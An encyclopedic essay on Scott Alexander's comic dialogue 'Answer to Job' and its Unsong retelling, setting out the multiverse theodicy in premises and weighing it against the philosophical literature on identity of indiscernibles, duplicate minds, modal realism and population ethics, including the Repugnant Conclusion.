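# Scott Alexander's "Answer to Job": a theodicy of creating every net-positive universe

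## The story and its argument

"Answer to Job" is a short comic dialogue that the American psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 15 March 2015. In it, God explains to Job, the suffering man of the Hebrew Bible, why a perfect creator made such an imperfect universe. God says he first made every possible perfect universe, then made flawed ones, including ours, because each adds happiness that would otherwise not exist. Philosophers of religion call this argument the multiverse theodicy, and several had defended it before Alexander wrote the dialogue. Two years later, he reworked it in "But For Another Gives Its Ease", chapter 71 of *Unsong*, a novel he published online in instalments.

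A theodicy is an explanation of why a perfectly good and all-powerful God permits evil. It responds to the problem of evil. As Monton (2010) states the problem in *Against Multiverse Theodicies*, bad things happen to creatures who don't deserve them, and this either rules out an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God or counts strongly against one. Such a God would know about the suffering, could stop it, and would presumably want to.

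Job is the Bible's great test case. He is blameless and rich. In the heavenly court a figure called the Satan, whom Davis (2001), in *The Sufferer's Wisdom*, likens to a chief prosecutor rather than a devil, asks whether Job really fears God for no good reason. God lets the Satan find out, and Job loses his herds, his children and his health. His friends assume that he must have sinned. Job denies it and demands that God account for what has happened. God does finally reply, out of a whirlwind, with a long speech about the foundations of the earth, the wild animals and the sea monster Leviathan, but gives no reason for Job's losses. Job submits, and God gives him back twice what he had. Alexander keeps the whirlwind, the boils and the double repayment, drops the Satan, and supplies the missing reason. (Under the title he apologises to Carl Jung, the Swiss psychologist, who had published a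 book called *Answer to Job* in 1952.)

### The dialogue of 2015

*Powers, Complete Mental Revision, Ultraintelligence, Posthumanity*, an online selection of Alexander's posts from Slate Star Codex Abridged, reprints the story. Job opens by asking why a perfect being would create a universe with so much evil in it. God asks what kind of universe Job would have preferred, and Job says a perfectly just and happy one. God has already made one, God replies, and it is "exactly as nice as you would expect". Job asks why God made this one as well, and God asks whether Job likes existing. Job says he does, but would rather exist in the other universe. God replies that a version of him already does.

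Job asks why God did not make this universe perfect too. God answers with a computational theory of identity, which holds that two minds with exactly the same information and experience are one mind. On that view, two people whose whole experience is bliss are the same person, so a second copy of the perfect universe would contain nobody new. By creating this universe instead, God added a population that is at least somewhat happy.

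Job asks whether God could have changed one trivial detail between perfect universes, such as making the sun a sphere in one and a cube in another, so that their inhabitants would have different experiences and count separately. God replies that he did that too, along with every other permutation. There turned out to be only about 10^(10^(10^(10^(10^984)))) of them, and after that no possible universe was left that one could reasonably call perfectly happy and just. So God started creating universes with small amounts of evil. When Job objects that the evil around him is not small, God explains that he was describing other universes. He used up the slightly flawed ones too, and then moved on to universes with immense amounts of evil.

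God says his goal is as much happiness and joy as possible, which means creating every possible being whose lifetime happiness exceeds its lifetime suffering. Job is one of these beings, but someone with his exact life history could exist only in a universe containing evil. So God made such a universe, after making all the happier and more virtuous versions of Job.

Job asks why he could not have been one of those other versions. God describes the most perfect universe of all. It has no space, because space separates beings from what they desire, and no time, because time brings change and decay. Its inhabitants have no bodies and no wants, and they sit on lotus thrones contemplating the perfection of all things. God asks whether Job would be happier if everything else were unmade, or whether he would just be dead while those beings went on sitting there. Job asks whether one of them is in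 some sense him. God answers that there is "no objective cosmic unemployment rate", a pun on Job's name which means that no fact settles how many universes have a Job.

The thrones come from Alexander's January 2014 essay "Wirehead Gods on Lotus Thrones". He first pictures distant descendants of humanity who have rewired their brains for permanent pleasure and sit in dingy rooms, and he finds them contemptible. He then pictures the same descendants as Buddhas on vast lotus thrones, is fairly happy with that future, and wonders whether he has changed anything but the setting. Some of this unease carries over into the dialogue. In the best universe God can make, a human reader would have trouble finding anything to do, and the idea of being moved there loses its appeal for Job once God has described it.

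Job's last objection concerns people whose lives are not worth living. God answers that a Job who knows of such people is a different Job from one who does not, and that the universe is still good on balance as long as they are a minority. Job wonders whether God might have made them as bodies without consciousness, and God declines to say. But Job knows that he himself is conscious, and now that he is bankrupt, bereaved and covered in boils, he would prefer never to have existed. "Hmmmmmmmm," says God, and the whirlwind disappears. God then heals Job, doubles his old fortune and gives him many beautiful children.

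### The argument in premises

Without the jokes, God's case comes to this:

1. God wants there to be as much happiness as possible, and can create anything that is possible.
2. A being whose life contains more happiness than suffering adds to the total.
3. An exact duplicate of something that already exists adds nothing.
4. The perfect universes that differ from one another are finite in number, and God has created them all.
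5. Our universe is good on balance.
6. So God creates our universe as well.

The short version of the argument uses premises 1, 2 and 5. If God wants the most happiness, lives with a surplus of happiness add to the total, and our universe has a surplus overall, then God has a reason to create our universe. This leaves a small gap, because premise 2 concerns single lives and premise 5 concerns a whole universe, some of whose inhabitants would have been better off not existing. The story addresses this gap only through God's remark about a minority.

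Premises 3 and 4 deal with a different worry, that God should have made something better instead. Premise 4 depends on premise 3, because if copies counted, God could keep duplicating the perfect universe forever. But premise 3 is not enough to establish premise 4. There might be infinitely many distinct perfect universes, such as one for every possible diameter of the sun. God simply says that the number was finite. Its being finite also helps his argument in another way. If infinitely many happy universes already existed, total happiness would be infinite, and adding ours would not increase it.

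God also needs premise 3 to explain why he doesn't mend our universe, which Job wants more than another perfect one. Suppose God removed the evils of our universe one by one. Each improved version would match a universe that, according to him, he has already created. Under premise 3, the mended universe would be one of those, so the only lasting effect of the repair would be that ours no longer existed. This is why God can treat "make this universe better" and "do not make this universe" as the same request. Without premise 3, the two requests would be different, and God's reply would address only the second.

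Alexander's theodicy differs from the best-known modern one, the free-will defence, which holds that God gave people freedom because freedom is worth having, and that evil comes from how people have used it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga also suggested, in an argument Monton discusses, that God may be unable to create universes in which free creatures always do right, even though such universes are logically possible. Alexander's God can make universes without evil and has made a colossal number of them. His reason for allowing evil in ours doesn't depend on anyone's choices, which avoids a standard difficulty for the free-will defence. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, asks whose freedom accounts for deer burning alive in forest fires millions of years ago. The dialogue explains a forest fire and a murder in the same way, as parts of a universe that God judged better than nothing.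 But God could have prevented both, so he must defend having chosen not to.

Alexander's argument is closer to that of Gottfried Leibniz, the German philosopher who coined the word "theodicy". Leibniz held that God surveyed all the possible worlds and created the best. A possible world is a complete way that everything could be, while a universe is one connected whole of space and time, so a single world might contain many universes. Leibniz had to maintain that every plague and earthquake is part of the best possible world. Alexander's God admits at once that ours is nowhere near the best universe, and its evils need not serve any further purpose inside it. Its existence only has to be better than its nonexistence. Pittard, in *The Skeptical Challenge of the Theistic Multiverse*, describes this as a lowering of standards, because God can create infinitely many universes without giving anything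 up, and so a universe can be fit for creation while falling well short of what discussions of evil usually demand. Leibniz's claim still holds for the whole collection of universes, which is the best possible.

### Who thought of it first

Alexander added a postscript to the dialogue: "According to comments, this was scooped by a Christian philosopher five years ago. Sigh." He did not name the philosopher. In 2017 a reader called gwern recalled the remark in the comments under the Unsong chapter, but mentioned only a philosophy article from a few years before. *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse* (Kraay 2010) appeared five years before the post, but only the date connects Klaas Kraay with the postscript, and the philosopher remains unidentified.

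The idea had earlier advocates. Li and Saad (2023), in *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics*, define the multiverse theodicy as the proposal that God created all and only the universes worth creating, and that ours, despite its evils, is one of them. They trace its advocates and sympathisers back to the 1970s. John McHarry published a version in 1978, holding that God would create every universe "which is better than nothing" (quoted by Monton). Peter Forrest followed in 1981 with a version in which, according to Monton, God creates the universes that are good on balance but never two that are very similar. Donald Turner argued in 2003 for every universe with a favourable balance of good over evil, which is close to Alexander's wording. Li and Saad also list a 2011 paper by Megill, published a year after Kraay's.

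Kraay came to the idea from a puzzle about God's choice among worlds. Either one world is best, or several tie for best, or the worlds get better without end. Each possibility has produced an argument for atheism. If one world is best, ours does not appear to be it. If several tie, God has no reason to pick one over the others. If there is no best, then whatever world God makes, a better creator could have made a better one. Kraay replies by describing what he calls the theistic multiverse, a world containing every universe above a certain threshold of value and no universe below it. Any other world either leaves out a universe worth creating or includes one that isn't, which makes it worse. So the theistic multiverse is the single best possible world, which rules out both a tie and an endless series of better worlds.

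Only the first argument remains, and Kraay thinks it has become harder to make. A critic can no longer point to some improvement that God might have made to our universe, since a better universe may well exist elsewhere. The critic has to show that ours was not worth creating at all. Alexander's Job faces the same task, and he brings up his boils to attempt it. The two accounts differ over what makes a universe good. Kraay allows for good-making features of any kind and leaves the threshold open, while Alexander's God counts only happiness and suffering. Kraay's argument is also mainly about what sort of world a believer should expect, which may be why Li and Saad cite the paper only for comparison and do not list it among works advocating the theodicy.

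Li and Saad open their attack on the theodicy with a creation myth that could pass for a summary of Alexander's plot. God creates all the perfect universes on the first day, the slightly imperfect ones on the second, and so on until nothing worth creating is left.

### The retelling in *Unsong*

The novel takes place in a universe where the mystical doctrines of the kabbalah are literally true and certain strings of syllables have magical power. By chapter 71, Ana Thurmond has worked out that the captain of her ship is Metatron, the angel who speaks with God's voice. Months earlier, her cousin Erica had said that anyone who could question Metatron should ask for the secret Name that lets its speaker rebuild the universe. Ana thought it irresponsible to rebuild the universe without evil before finding out why God had put evil in it, so she asks Metatron why.

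This time God begins with the theory, which ranks the possible worlds from best to worst (by "worlds" he means what philosophers call universes). A creator who has made the best one should go on to make the next, since it has beauty and happiness too, and continue down the list until the bad in a world exceeds the good. Some worlds above that point, including ours, contain a great deal of evil. The initials of God's opening sentence also have a use in the plot. A reader called holomanga noticed that they match the secret Name and the first letters of the novel's chapters.

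Ana then has a vision of Job, which is a revised version of the 2015 dialogue. The thrones are now gold. Instead of using a computational theory of identity, God argues from his own position outside space. He sees no difference between a left hand and a right hand, and if two things are the same, they are one thing. Two universes are distinct only if they differ in what he calls their seed, the hidden structure from which each one grows. A garden also replaces the enormous number. A world of pure bliss with a giant letter aleph in the middle is at its bright centre, next to another with a giant bet. After a million million of these, God needs stranger and stranger devices to keep the worlds distinct, and the stranger they are, the more they tend towards evil. Job's world grows at the far edge, in a waste where any other seed would have produced an abomination, and it comes out good only through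 a long series of coincidences.

Job suggests that he has boils so that there can be two universes, one with the boils and one without, instead of only one. God replies that this is not exactly right, because he does not decide about boils case by case. He creates seeds, which grow as their structure dictates. But he concedes that he could have created only seeds in which nobody ever gets boils. He created the others too because the universes with boils also have wonders and joys and saints, and "I will not deny them existence". This concession undoes most of the distance that the seeds put between God and particular evils, since he can see what each seed will become and therefore chose the boils along with the saints.

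Job asks how many wonders one case of boils is worth. God reminds him of Abraham, who got God to agree to spare Sodom for the sake of fifty righteous people, then forty, and finally ten, but no fewer. If God would not hold back from destroying for the sake of a handful of good people, he will hardly hold back from creating. God has given Job a precedent instead of a number, and the precedent is doubtful, because the innocent of Sodom died in the punishment of the guilty, while Job suffers so that other people can have joy. Job asks whether he should just suffer quietly. Until he dies, God says, after which his soul can have eternal bliss. Job tells God, with an obscenity, that this is not much of a consolation. The 2015 version contains no such promise.

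God then gives the speech from the Bible about the cornerstone of the earth, the Pleiades, Behemoth and Leviathan. The Book of Job states no connection between these wonders and Job's losses, but in Alexander's story they are part of the argument, because they all grew from the same seed that gave Job his boils. God offers to end all of it with a word. Job repents, in the biblical phrases, and asks why he could not have heard this sooner. The reason is that his ignorance starts the chain of coincidences on which the goodness of the universe depends. God gives him back what he lost and forbids him to repeat the explanation. If people ask what God told him, he is to say "Go fish". Job's secrecy also explains why the Book of Job gives no reason for his suffering.

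The vision ends there, and Ana does not accept it. She says God should have offered people the choice. He did offer it to Adam Kadmon, the primordial human of the kabbalah and, in the novel, the seed of our universe, but Ana means the people who have to live here. In the novel the damned also suffer for ever in Hell, and Ana tells God that as long as they do, he was wrong to call the universe good. God agrees and concludes that Hell must not be eternal. He said only that the universe grew from a good seed, not that it is good now.

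That reply changes premise 5. In the 2015 story, Job could cite his own misery as evidence that God had miscounted, and God could respond only by curing him. In 2017, the claim that our universe is good on balance covers its whole history, including the future, so nobody living partway through it can check whether the good outweighs the bad. When Ana asks how Hell will end, God tells her to "come and see," and Leviathan swallows the ship.

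## Identity, copies and modal realism

Job asks why God did not make this universe perfect too. God's answer relies on the computational theory of identity, which counts people by their experiences rather than their bodies.

Leibniz held a more general principle, the identity of indiscernibles, under which things alike in every property are one thing. If two universes differ only in the position of one grain of sand on a planet that nobody ever visits, Leibniz's principle allows them to be distinct. On the computational theory, the same people live in both, because nobody's experience differs between them.

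A universe identical to Job's except for a cubic sun would add only the people whose experiences the sun changes. A woman there who looks up at noon has an experience that nobody under a spherical sun has, so she is a new person. A man who lives his whole life in a deep cave and never hears the sun described may have the same experiences in both universes, in which case God has made him only once.

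This makes God's finite total easier to believe. A sun could have infinitely many possible diameters, but a difference too small for anyone to detect produces no new people. If a mind can store at most N bits and passes through at most T successive states, it can have at most 2^(NT) different histories, which is enormous but finite. But an all-powerful creator could presumably build a bigger mind or let one live longer, and the dialogue gives no reason for him to stop.

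### Whether copies count

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, asks whether two brains that match atom for atom produce two streams of experience or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and he argues for Duplication. He leaves aside whether there would be two persons, since one person might have the same experience twice. Alexander's God wants as much happiness as possible, and if Duplication is true, a second perfect universe would double the amount of bliss even if it contained nobody new. So to justify creating only one, God needs Unification as well as his theory of identity.

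Bostrom first considers someone deciding whether to copy a brain that is in agony. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so avoiding extra pain is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could become less wrong because an exact match for the victim's brain state happened to exist elsewhere. Such matches may well exist. If the universe is infinite, as he thought the cosmological data suggested, chance processes will almost certainly have produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would exist whatever anyone did.

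Counting identical experiences only once would also undermine scientific evidence. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 degrees above absolute zero when it is really 2.7. Ordinarily this does no harm, because correct readings vastly outnumber wrong ones. But if duplicates don't count, each possible experience of reading 3.1 counts once, as does each possible experience of reading 2.7. The correct reading would then no longer be the more common one, and scientists couldn't learn the temperature by measuring it.

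Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs, while someone swaps their matching parts one at a time. No single swap moves you to the other end, yet you finish there, so Zuboff concluded that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is no argument against Duplication, because two matching streams of experience, one for each lump of matter, would account for everything in the case.

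God could accept the result about pain, since it is consistent to say that if a second heaven adds no joy, a second torture chamber adds no suffering. The infinite case is harder for him because his creation resembles it. He has already made every universe worth making, so on Unification nothing Job does for a neighbour can create a good experience that would not have existed anyway. God might say that Job's choices still determine how the neighbour's life goes in this universe. But if that is a good enough reason for Job to help, Job could ask why it isn't a good enough reason for God to help too.

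Alexander was more tentative about copies in *The Hour I First Believed*, an April Fools' Day post published on Slate Star Codex in 2018. He writes that if consciousness is a mathematical object, two copies of one consciousness might be impossible, and a second copy would just be the same stream of experience on two physical substrates. He then imagines a computer that runs a million exact simulations of a person and alters them slightly, at which point 99.9999% of the person is in the simulation. This seems to count the copies separately, contrary to the earlier idea. If the altered simulations are all identical, there are only two minds under that idea, one simulated and one not, and no reason to weight them a million to one. The first reader to comment, RavenclawPrefect, asked whether making an atomic replica of someone on the Moon would leave the person on Earth half as conscious.

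### Monton's two objections

Monton argues that however many universes God has made, God could add to the goodness of reality by duplicating a good one, so no collection of universes is the best possible. Defenders of the multiverse theodicy usually reply by appealing to the identity of indiscernibles, which rules out exact duplicates. McHarry says openly that he is assuming the principle, but Monton complains that Turner and Kraay write as if it needed no defence.

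Monton thinks the principle is false. Most of these philosophers agree that God could make two universes that differ only in the distance between two particles, so it would be odd if he couldn't make two in which the distances are the same. Monton also cites work by Stephen French and Michael Redhead on quantum mechanics, in which two distinct particles can share all their properties, including their relations to each other. Even if the principle is true, God can easily satisfy it by making a perfect copy and giving it a new name in his own mind. The copy then has a property the original lacks, which is that God calls it "Universe #2".

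Alexander's God can answer this better than the philosophers Monton was criticising, because his theory is only about minds. Even if two electrons might share every property and still be two, it wouldn't follow that two minds could. Giving a universe a private name changes nothing that anyone in it experiences, so the people in Universe #2 are still the people in Universe #1. But this answer depends on the claim that matching experiences count once, and Monton also rejects a version of that claim, on the grounds that Sam and Sarah have reason to want a happy marriage even if John and Jane already have one exactly like it.

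Monton's other objection concerns pointless suffering. He describes a universe, U, which is good on balance but in which one creature suffers for no purpose. Nice-U is the same except that God spares the creature, perhaps by making it a zombie (a body that behaves normally but has no consciousness) for as long as the suffering would have lasted. Monton asks why God would create U when he could make a second Nice-U instead. The philosopher Michael Almeida had argued that if God left out a universe like U, the total value would be lower than it could have been. Monton replies that another Nice-U would add more value than U.

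Alexander's God would say that a second copy of Nice-U would add nobody new. Once he has made Nice-U, he can only choose between creating U and creating nothing more, and U is good on balance.

His own theory of identity creates a problem for him. Suppose that U contains a million happy people, each with a lifetime surplus of 10 units of happiness, and one creature whose life comes to minus 5. Nobody else ever learns of its suffering. U's total is 9,999,995. But in a Nice-U where the creature is a zombie throughout, the million happy people have exactly the same experiences, so by his theory they already exist. Creating U adds only the creature, at minus 5. A God who counts people this way should judge a universe by the people it adds, so he should not create U.

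God has an answer to part of this. He points out that a Job who knows that miserable people exist is a different Job from one who doesn't, so misery that others know about does bring new people into existence. Job then asks whether the miserable could be zombies. Everyone else in that universe would have the same experiences as in ours, and on God's theory they would be the same people, so the real version adds only the miserable. In the text that Slate Star Codex Abridged reprints, God grants that the zombie universe has advantages but objects that it would turn charity into a lie and make him a deceiver. A God who wants as much happiness as possible would need to explain why honesty is worth so much suffering. God adds that Job has no evidence that the miserable aren't zombies, but Job is covered in boils and knows that his own suffering is real.

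God could appeal to variety instead. Derek Parfit compared reality to the Louvre, which would be a worse collection if copies of the *Mona Lisa* replaced its lesser paintings. Monton answers that U differs from a second Nice-U only in containing a creature that suffers pointlessly, which a good God would not want in his collection.

### Whether Job could have been happier

Job would rather have been one of the happier versions of himself. God's joke about the unemployment rate, that no fact determines how many universes have a Job, makes most sense in terms of the American philosopher David Lewis's counterpart theory. Lewis held that nobody exists in more than one world. On his view, "Job could have been happy" means that some other world contains a happy counterpart of Job, someone who resembles him closely enough in the respects that matter to the speaker. A rich farmer with boils on one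 arm resembles Job in most ways, while a bodiless being on a lotus throne hardly resembles him at all. Someone who counts only the farmers will find fewer Jobs than someone who also counts the beings on thrones, and neither is mistaken. In Unsong, God asks whether a version of Job who was a wicked idolater, or exactly like Noah in every way, would still be Job.

God can tell Job that a version of him lives in the perfect universe and says hi, but this is not much comfort if there is also no answer to whether anyone there is really him. The philosopher Saul Kripke complained that Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 American presidential election, would not care whether somebody resembling him had won in another world. Job could say the same about his counterpart in the perfect universe.

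God also makes the stronger claim that someone with Job's exact life history could exist only in a universe containing evil. Philosophers call this kind of argument a non-identity theodicy, after Parfit's work on choices that determine who will exist. Leibniz had the idea in the seventeenth century. In a passage quoted in *Non-Identity Theodicy* (Vitale, 2017), he compares people who resent God for permitting Adam and Eve's sin to a half-noble son who resents his father for marrying beneath him, even though the father would have had a different son with another wife.

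Robert Adams revived the argument in the 1970s. He starts from Kripke's suggestion that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm. Which egg meets which sperm depends on who meets whom and when, and therefore on past wars, plagues and earthquakes. Without those, none of us would exist. Vitale builds a full theodicy on this, with three conditions: the people who exist could not have existed unless God allowed evil, God offers each of them a life that is great overall (including an eternal afterlife), and God creates them out of a desire to love them.

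Adams's argument accounts for less of Job's suffering than Alexander's does. If a person's origin fixes who he is, Job was already Job before the boils, and God could have spared him without replacing him. Adams answers that the policy of allowing evil has benefited each generation by bringing it into existence, and that no generation is entitled to have God end the policy when its own turn to suffer comes. Alexander's God doesn't need that answer, because he identifies Job by his whole life, including the boils. But on that view, a Job who recovered a day sooner would have been somebody else. It also follows that no doctor has ever made a patient's life better than it would otherwise have been, and that God's cure at the end of the story only determined which of two men existed.

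The main objection to these theodicies is that a choice can be wrong without making anyone worse off. Hill, in *Why God Allows Undeserved Horrendous Evil*, discusses Parfit's example of a society deciding how to use its resources. Under Depletion, everyone does slightly better for five hundred years, after which all lives are barely worth living, while under Conservation lives stay very good indefinitely. The choice affects who is born, so the people of the depleted future owe their existence to Depletion and can't complain that it harmed them. Choosing Depletion still seems plainly wrong. Similarly, God may have wronged nobody by creating people who suffer, but still have chosen badly if he could have created happier people instead.

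Vitale replies that God creates out of love for particular people, not to maximise value, much as Vitale married his wife because he loved her and not because she compared well with others. In a later book, which Hill quotes, Vitale adds that a society choosing Depletion can't claim this motive, since it can't foresee which individuals it will produce. Hill thinks choosing Depletion would still be wrong even if we could foresee those people and chose it in order to give them life. He replies instead that God, unlike the society, can make both the people who never suffer and the people who do, an option he labels "Why Not Both?" Alexander gives the same answer, which suits a God who wants the most happiness better than Vitale's does. But Hill also gives everyone who suffers an infinitely good afterlife, which Job is not promised in Alexander's 2015 version.

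Hill must also show that God could not have created the same people without the pain. He imagines God intervening throughout evolution so that our ancestors behave just as they did but feel nothing. Hill denies that we would exist at the end of that history, because he holds that any change in the process that produced a creature would have produced a mere duplicate. He argues that drawing the line anywhere else looks arbitrary, and that this view helps a theist explain evil. The second reason is more a motive for wanting the view to be true than evidence that it is. Alexander's God can't adopt the view anyway, because on the computational theory, people at the end of the painless history whose experiences matched ours would be us. So an animal that burned to death unseen millions of years ago did not have to feel anything for Job to exist.

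### Universes that nobody selected

Lewis also believed in a vast number of universes. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he defended modal realism, the view that every possible world exists as concretely as ours. For Lewis, a world is a single connected space and time, which Monton would call a universe. Something is possible if it happens in at least one of these worlds, and necessary if it happens in all of them. Our world is actual only in the way that this place is "here", so people in other worlds can truly call theirs actual too.

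Nobody created or selected Lewis's worlds. In some of them every creature suffers throughout its life, since this is logically possible. Alexander's God refuses to create universes in which the bad outweighs the good, and his claim to be good depends on this refusal. If modal realism were true, the universes he rejects and the ones he wants would all exist whatever he decided, so he could not claim to have added Job's happiness to reality or to have kept anything out. If he had created every possible universe, he would be responsible for the worst of them. Monton sees the same drawback in Parfit's suggestion that every possible universe might exist because it is best that they all do.

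Adams had put a human version of this worry to Lewis, asking why anyone should prevent an evil here if it will happen in some other world anyway. Lewis answered that people properly care about what they themselves do and about those around them. Only someone who aimed to improve the sum of good across all worlds would have nothing to do, and Alexander's God has that aim.

Kraay's theistic multiverse does have a God who selects, but it faces a related difficulty. If God exists necessarily and must create the best possible world, and a single world is best, then no other world was possible. Philosophers call this modal collapse. Almeida, whom Monton quotes, thinks it leaves "no free will and no moral responsibility". Monton lists several replies. God might create out of love without having to, his creatures might act freely in universes he had to create, or a believer might accept that everything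 happens necessarily. Almeida's own proposal is theistic modal realism, on which "possible" just means happening in some universe that exists. Job could then have been happy, because a happier Job lives in another universe. Monton objects that the whole collection of universes surely could have been different.

Modal collapse also weakens God's defence. It makes the hellish universes he declined to create impossible, so he deserves no more credit for their absence than for the absence of square circles. It also means he is wrong to tell Job in *Unsong* that he could have created only universes without boils. Uckelman, in *Against the Theistic Multiverse*, argues that Kraay has only moved the old objections from possible worlds to possible universes, and that in their new form they undermine his claim that the best world is unique. Kraay himself denies that a theistic multiverse can defeat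 arguments from evil.

Alexander later wrote about a multiverse in which no God selects which universes exist. *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, a 2025 post on Slate Star Codex's successor, Astral Codex Ten, presents the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all possible mathematical objects exist. On this hypothesis, a universe is a starting condition plus rules for how it develops. If the rules produce conscious beings, those beings have experiences without anyone having to build or run anything. In a follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, Alexander explains that on this view possibility and existence are the same, and a reader, Kenny Easwaran, compares the idea to Lewis's modal realism.

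Alexander can't treat infinitely many universes as equally likely places for an observer to be, so he weights them by simplicity. The simplest might get half the total weight, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, which adds up to one. Simpler universes, as he puts it, "exist more". The ranking ignores goodness, so a universe with simple laws and endless misery would outweigh a complicated paradise. Nobody has to justify this, since nobody chose the ranking. If existence comes in degrees, Job could also have asked whether a God who couldn't add a second copy of the perfect universe could still have made the first one exist more.

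The 2018 post on Slate Star Codex, which also assumes Tegmark's multiverse, does include something like God. Superintelligent machines in separate universes predict one another's behaviour and agree to merge their values, forming a single being that tries to maximise everyone's welfare. This being did not choose which universes exist, and it can't act in those its members don't control. It may be able to simulate people at the moment they die, so that their consciousness continues somewhere better. This works only if an exact copy of a dying person is the same person. In the earlier "Answer to Job", God uses the same premise to explain to Job why he didn't make a second perfect universe.

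## Whether adding flawed universes makes things better

Even if God is right about copies, he has a reason to create Job's universe only if adding a flawed universe to a collection of perfect ones improves the whole. He assumes it does because he is a total utilitarian, someone who thinks the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, whoever has it. If N people live at an average welfare level of Q, the sum is N × Q, so God can raise it by making people happier or by creating more happy people. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, compares 100 people at level 10 with 200 people at level 5. Both populations total 1,000, so a total utilitarian ranks them equally. Total utilitarians also need a zero point for welfare, and Greaves says in *Population axiology* that they generally put it where a life becomes worth living.

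God relies on this view when he prefers a perfect universe plus a somewhat happy one to the perfect universe alone, because the total happiness is greater. A God who cared about average happiness would have stopped after creating every perfect universe, since each flawed one lowered the average.

### Three tests for creation

A God who creates flawed universes as well as perfect ones has to decide which are too flawed to create. Monton asks early on which universes God would consider worth creating, and Alexander's God gives three different answers.

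Alexander's stated aim requires each individual's happiness to exceed their suffering. His reply about people who would rather not have been born requires instead that they be a minority. In Unsong, he tests whether good outweighs bad in the universe as a whole.

These tests can give different results. In a universe with six people at +1 and four at −10, the miserable are a minority, but the sum is −34. In another, with four people at +10 and six at −1, most people are miserable, but the sum is +34. A total utilitarian should create only the second universe, although it fails the minority test.

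The individual test gives different results again, depending on what God means by it. If everybody he creates has to pass, he should create neither universe. If he must create everybody who would pass, he may have to create both, since each could contain a happy person who can't exist anywhere else. He might have to create a universe of a billion people in agony because it also had one inhabitant at +1. Only the net test fits his stated aim of creating as much happiness as possible.

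Comparing the number of good and bad lives would be a reasonable way to judge whether a universe is net positive if bad lives were about as bad as good lives are good. In a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discussed surveys suggesting that about 10% of people have lives below zero. If so, the human total is positive unless the average bad life is more than nine times as bad as the average good life is good. In another survey he cites, 16% of Americans said their lives contained more suffering than happiness, 40% said the reverse and 44% said the two were even. Those figures lower the limit to two and a half times. By either estimate, bad lives are a clear minority, but whether our universe is net positive depends on how bad the worst lives are, and the percentages neither measure that nor include animals.

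### From mere addition to the Repugnant Conclusion

If our universe is net-positive, it seems obvious that adding it to the others makes things better. But in 1984 Derek Parfit showed that the same reasoning, applied to people, leads to an unwelcome conclusion.

Alexander went through the steps himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Start with 5 billion people at happiness 100, the highest level possible. Add another 5 billion at 80, who take nothing from the others. This looks like an improvement, or at least no loss. Now replace all of them with 10 billion people at 95. The average rises from 90 to 95 and nobody is worse off than anybody else, so this looks better too. By repeating the two steps, one reaches an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and each step seemed to improve on the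 last. Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion. (Alexander ends with a trillion people at 0.01, which is too few. Their happiness sums to 10 billion, against 500 billion at the start, so he needs more than 50 trillion people. His steps double the population each time and would pass that number at the fourteenth.)

Li and Saad apply the argument to universes instead of people. They start from the principle that adding a universe worth creating always makes the world better, which they call Universe Mere Addition. Defenders of the multiverse theodicy need something like this principle to explain why God would create every such universe instead of stopping at the perfect ones.

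If a perfect universe is worth 100 and ours is worth 1, ten perfect universes total 1,000. Adding ours raises the total to 1,001 but lowers the average to 91. Eleven universes worth 92 each would have a higher total (1,012), a higher average and an even spread of value, so they seem better than the mixed collection. These two steps, adding a universe like ours and then levelling the values, can be repeated, with a smaller gain from levelling each time.

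| Number of universes | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 92 | 1,012 |
| 12 | 85 | 1,020 |
| about 1,000 | 2 | about 2,000 |
| about 10,000 | 1.1 | about 11,000 |

By this reasoning, ten thousand universes barely better than ours are preferable to ten perfect ones. Li and Saad ask the reader to imagine that each of the ten thousand has wars, genocides and famines as bad as ours, and differs mainly in that "Reviewer #2", academic slang for a hostile peer reviewer, unfairly rejects one fewer paper.

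God can reply that he never makes this trade. He keeps the perfect universes and adds ours to them, so nobody in the perfect ones loses anything. That removes some of the repugnance, but it doesn't save his reason for creating ours. If the perfect ten are better than the flawed ten thousand, one of the steps between them must be wrong. The levelling steps seem fine, since they raise both the total and the average, so the mistake is probably in the additions.

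### The argument that God would leave something out

Li and Saad go on to argue directly that God did not create every universe worth creating. They use three premises.

Universe Mere Addition Failure says that, in at least one case, adding universes worth creating to a collection of universes worth creating makes the collection worse. This follows if the additions caused the problem described above. Invariant Worsening says that if something makes one world worse, it also makes any equally good or better world worse. For example, spoiled vegetables that ruin a mediocre pizza would also ruin an excellent one. No Creative Worsening says that God never creates universes whose presence makes the world worse. It doesn't require him to make the best world or to avoid evil.

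We can call the collection that gets worse the sample, and the universes whose addition makes it worse the spoilers. Both belong to the full multiverse, which contains everything worth creating. We can then remove the spoilers from the full multiverse and compare what remains with the sample.

If the remainder is at least as good as the sample, then by Invariant Worsening, putting the spoilers back makes the remainder worse, so God should have left them out. If the remainder is worse than the sample, the cause must be the universes it contains that the sample lacks. Putting the spoilers back then has two possible results. If it makes things worse, God should have left the spoilers out. If the full multiverse is at least as good as the remainder, then by Invariant Worsening, the universes that made the remainder worse also make the full multiverse worse, and God should have left those out.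 In every case, the full multiverse contains something that a good God would not have created.

Invariant Worsening could be challenged on the grounds that the value of adding a universe may depend on which others exist, just as chocolate spoils a pizza with tomato sauce but might improve one without it. Li and Saad reply that what we ought to do here would then depend on universes that we can never affect. They also consider equality, since adding a splendid universe might spoil a collection of equally mediocre ones but not a collection of other splendid ones. But their argument never involves adding a universe that is better than the average of those already there, and the full multiverse is already extremely unequal.

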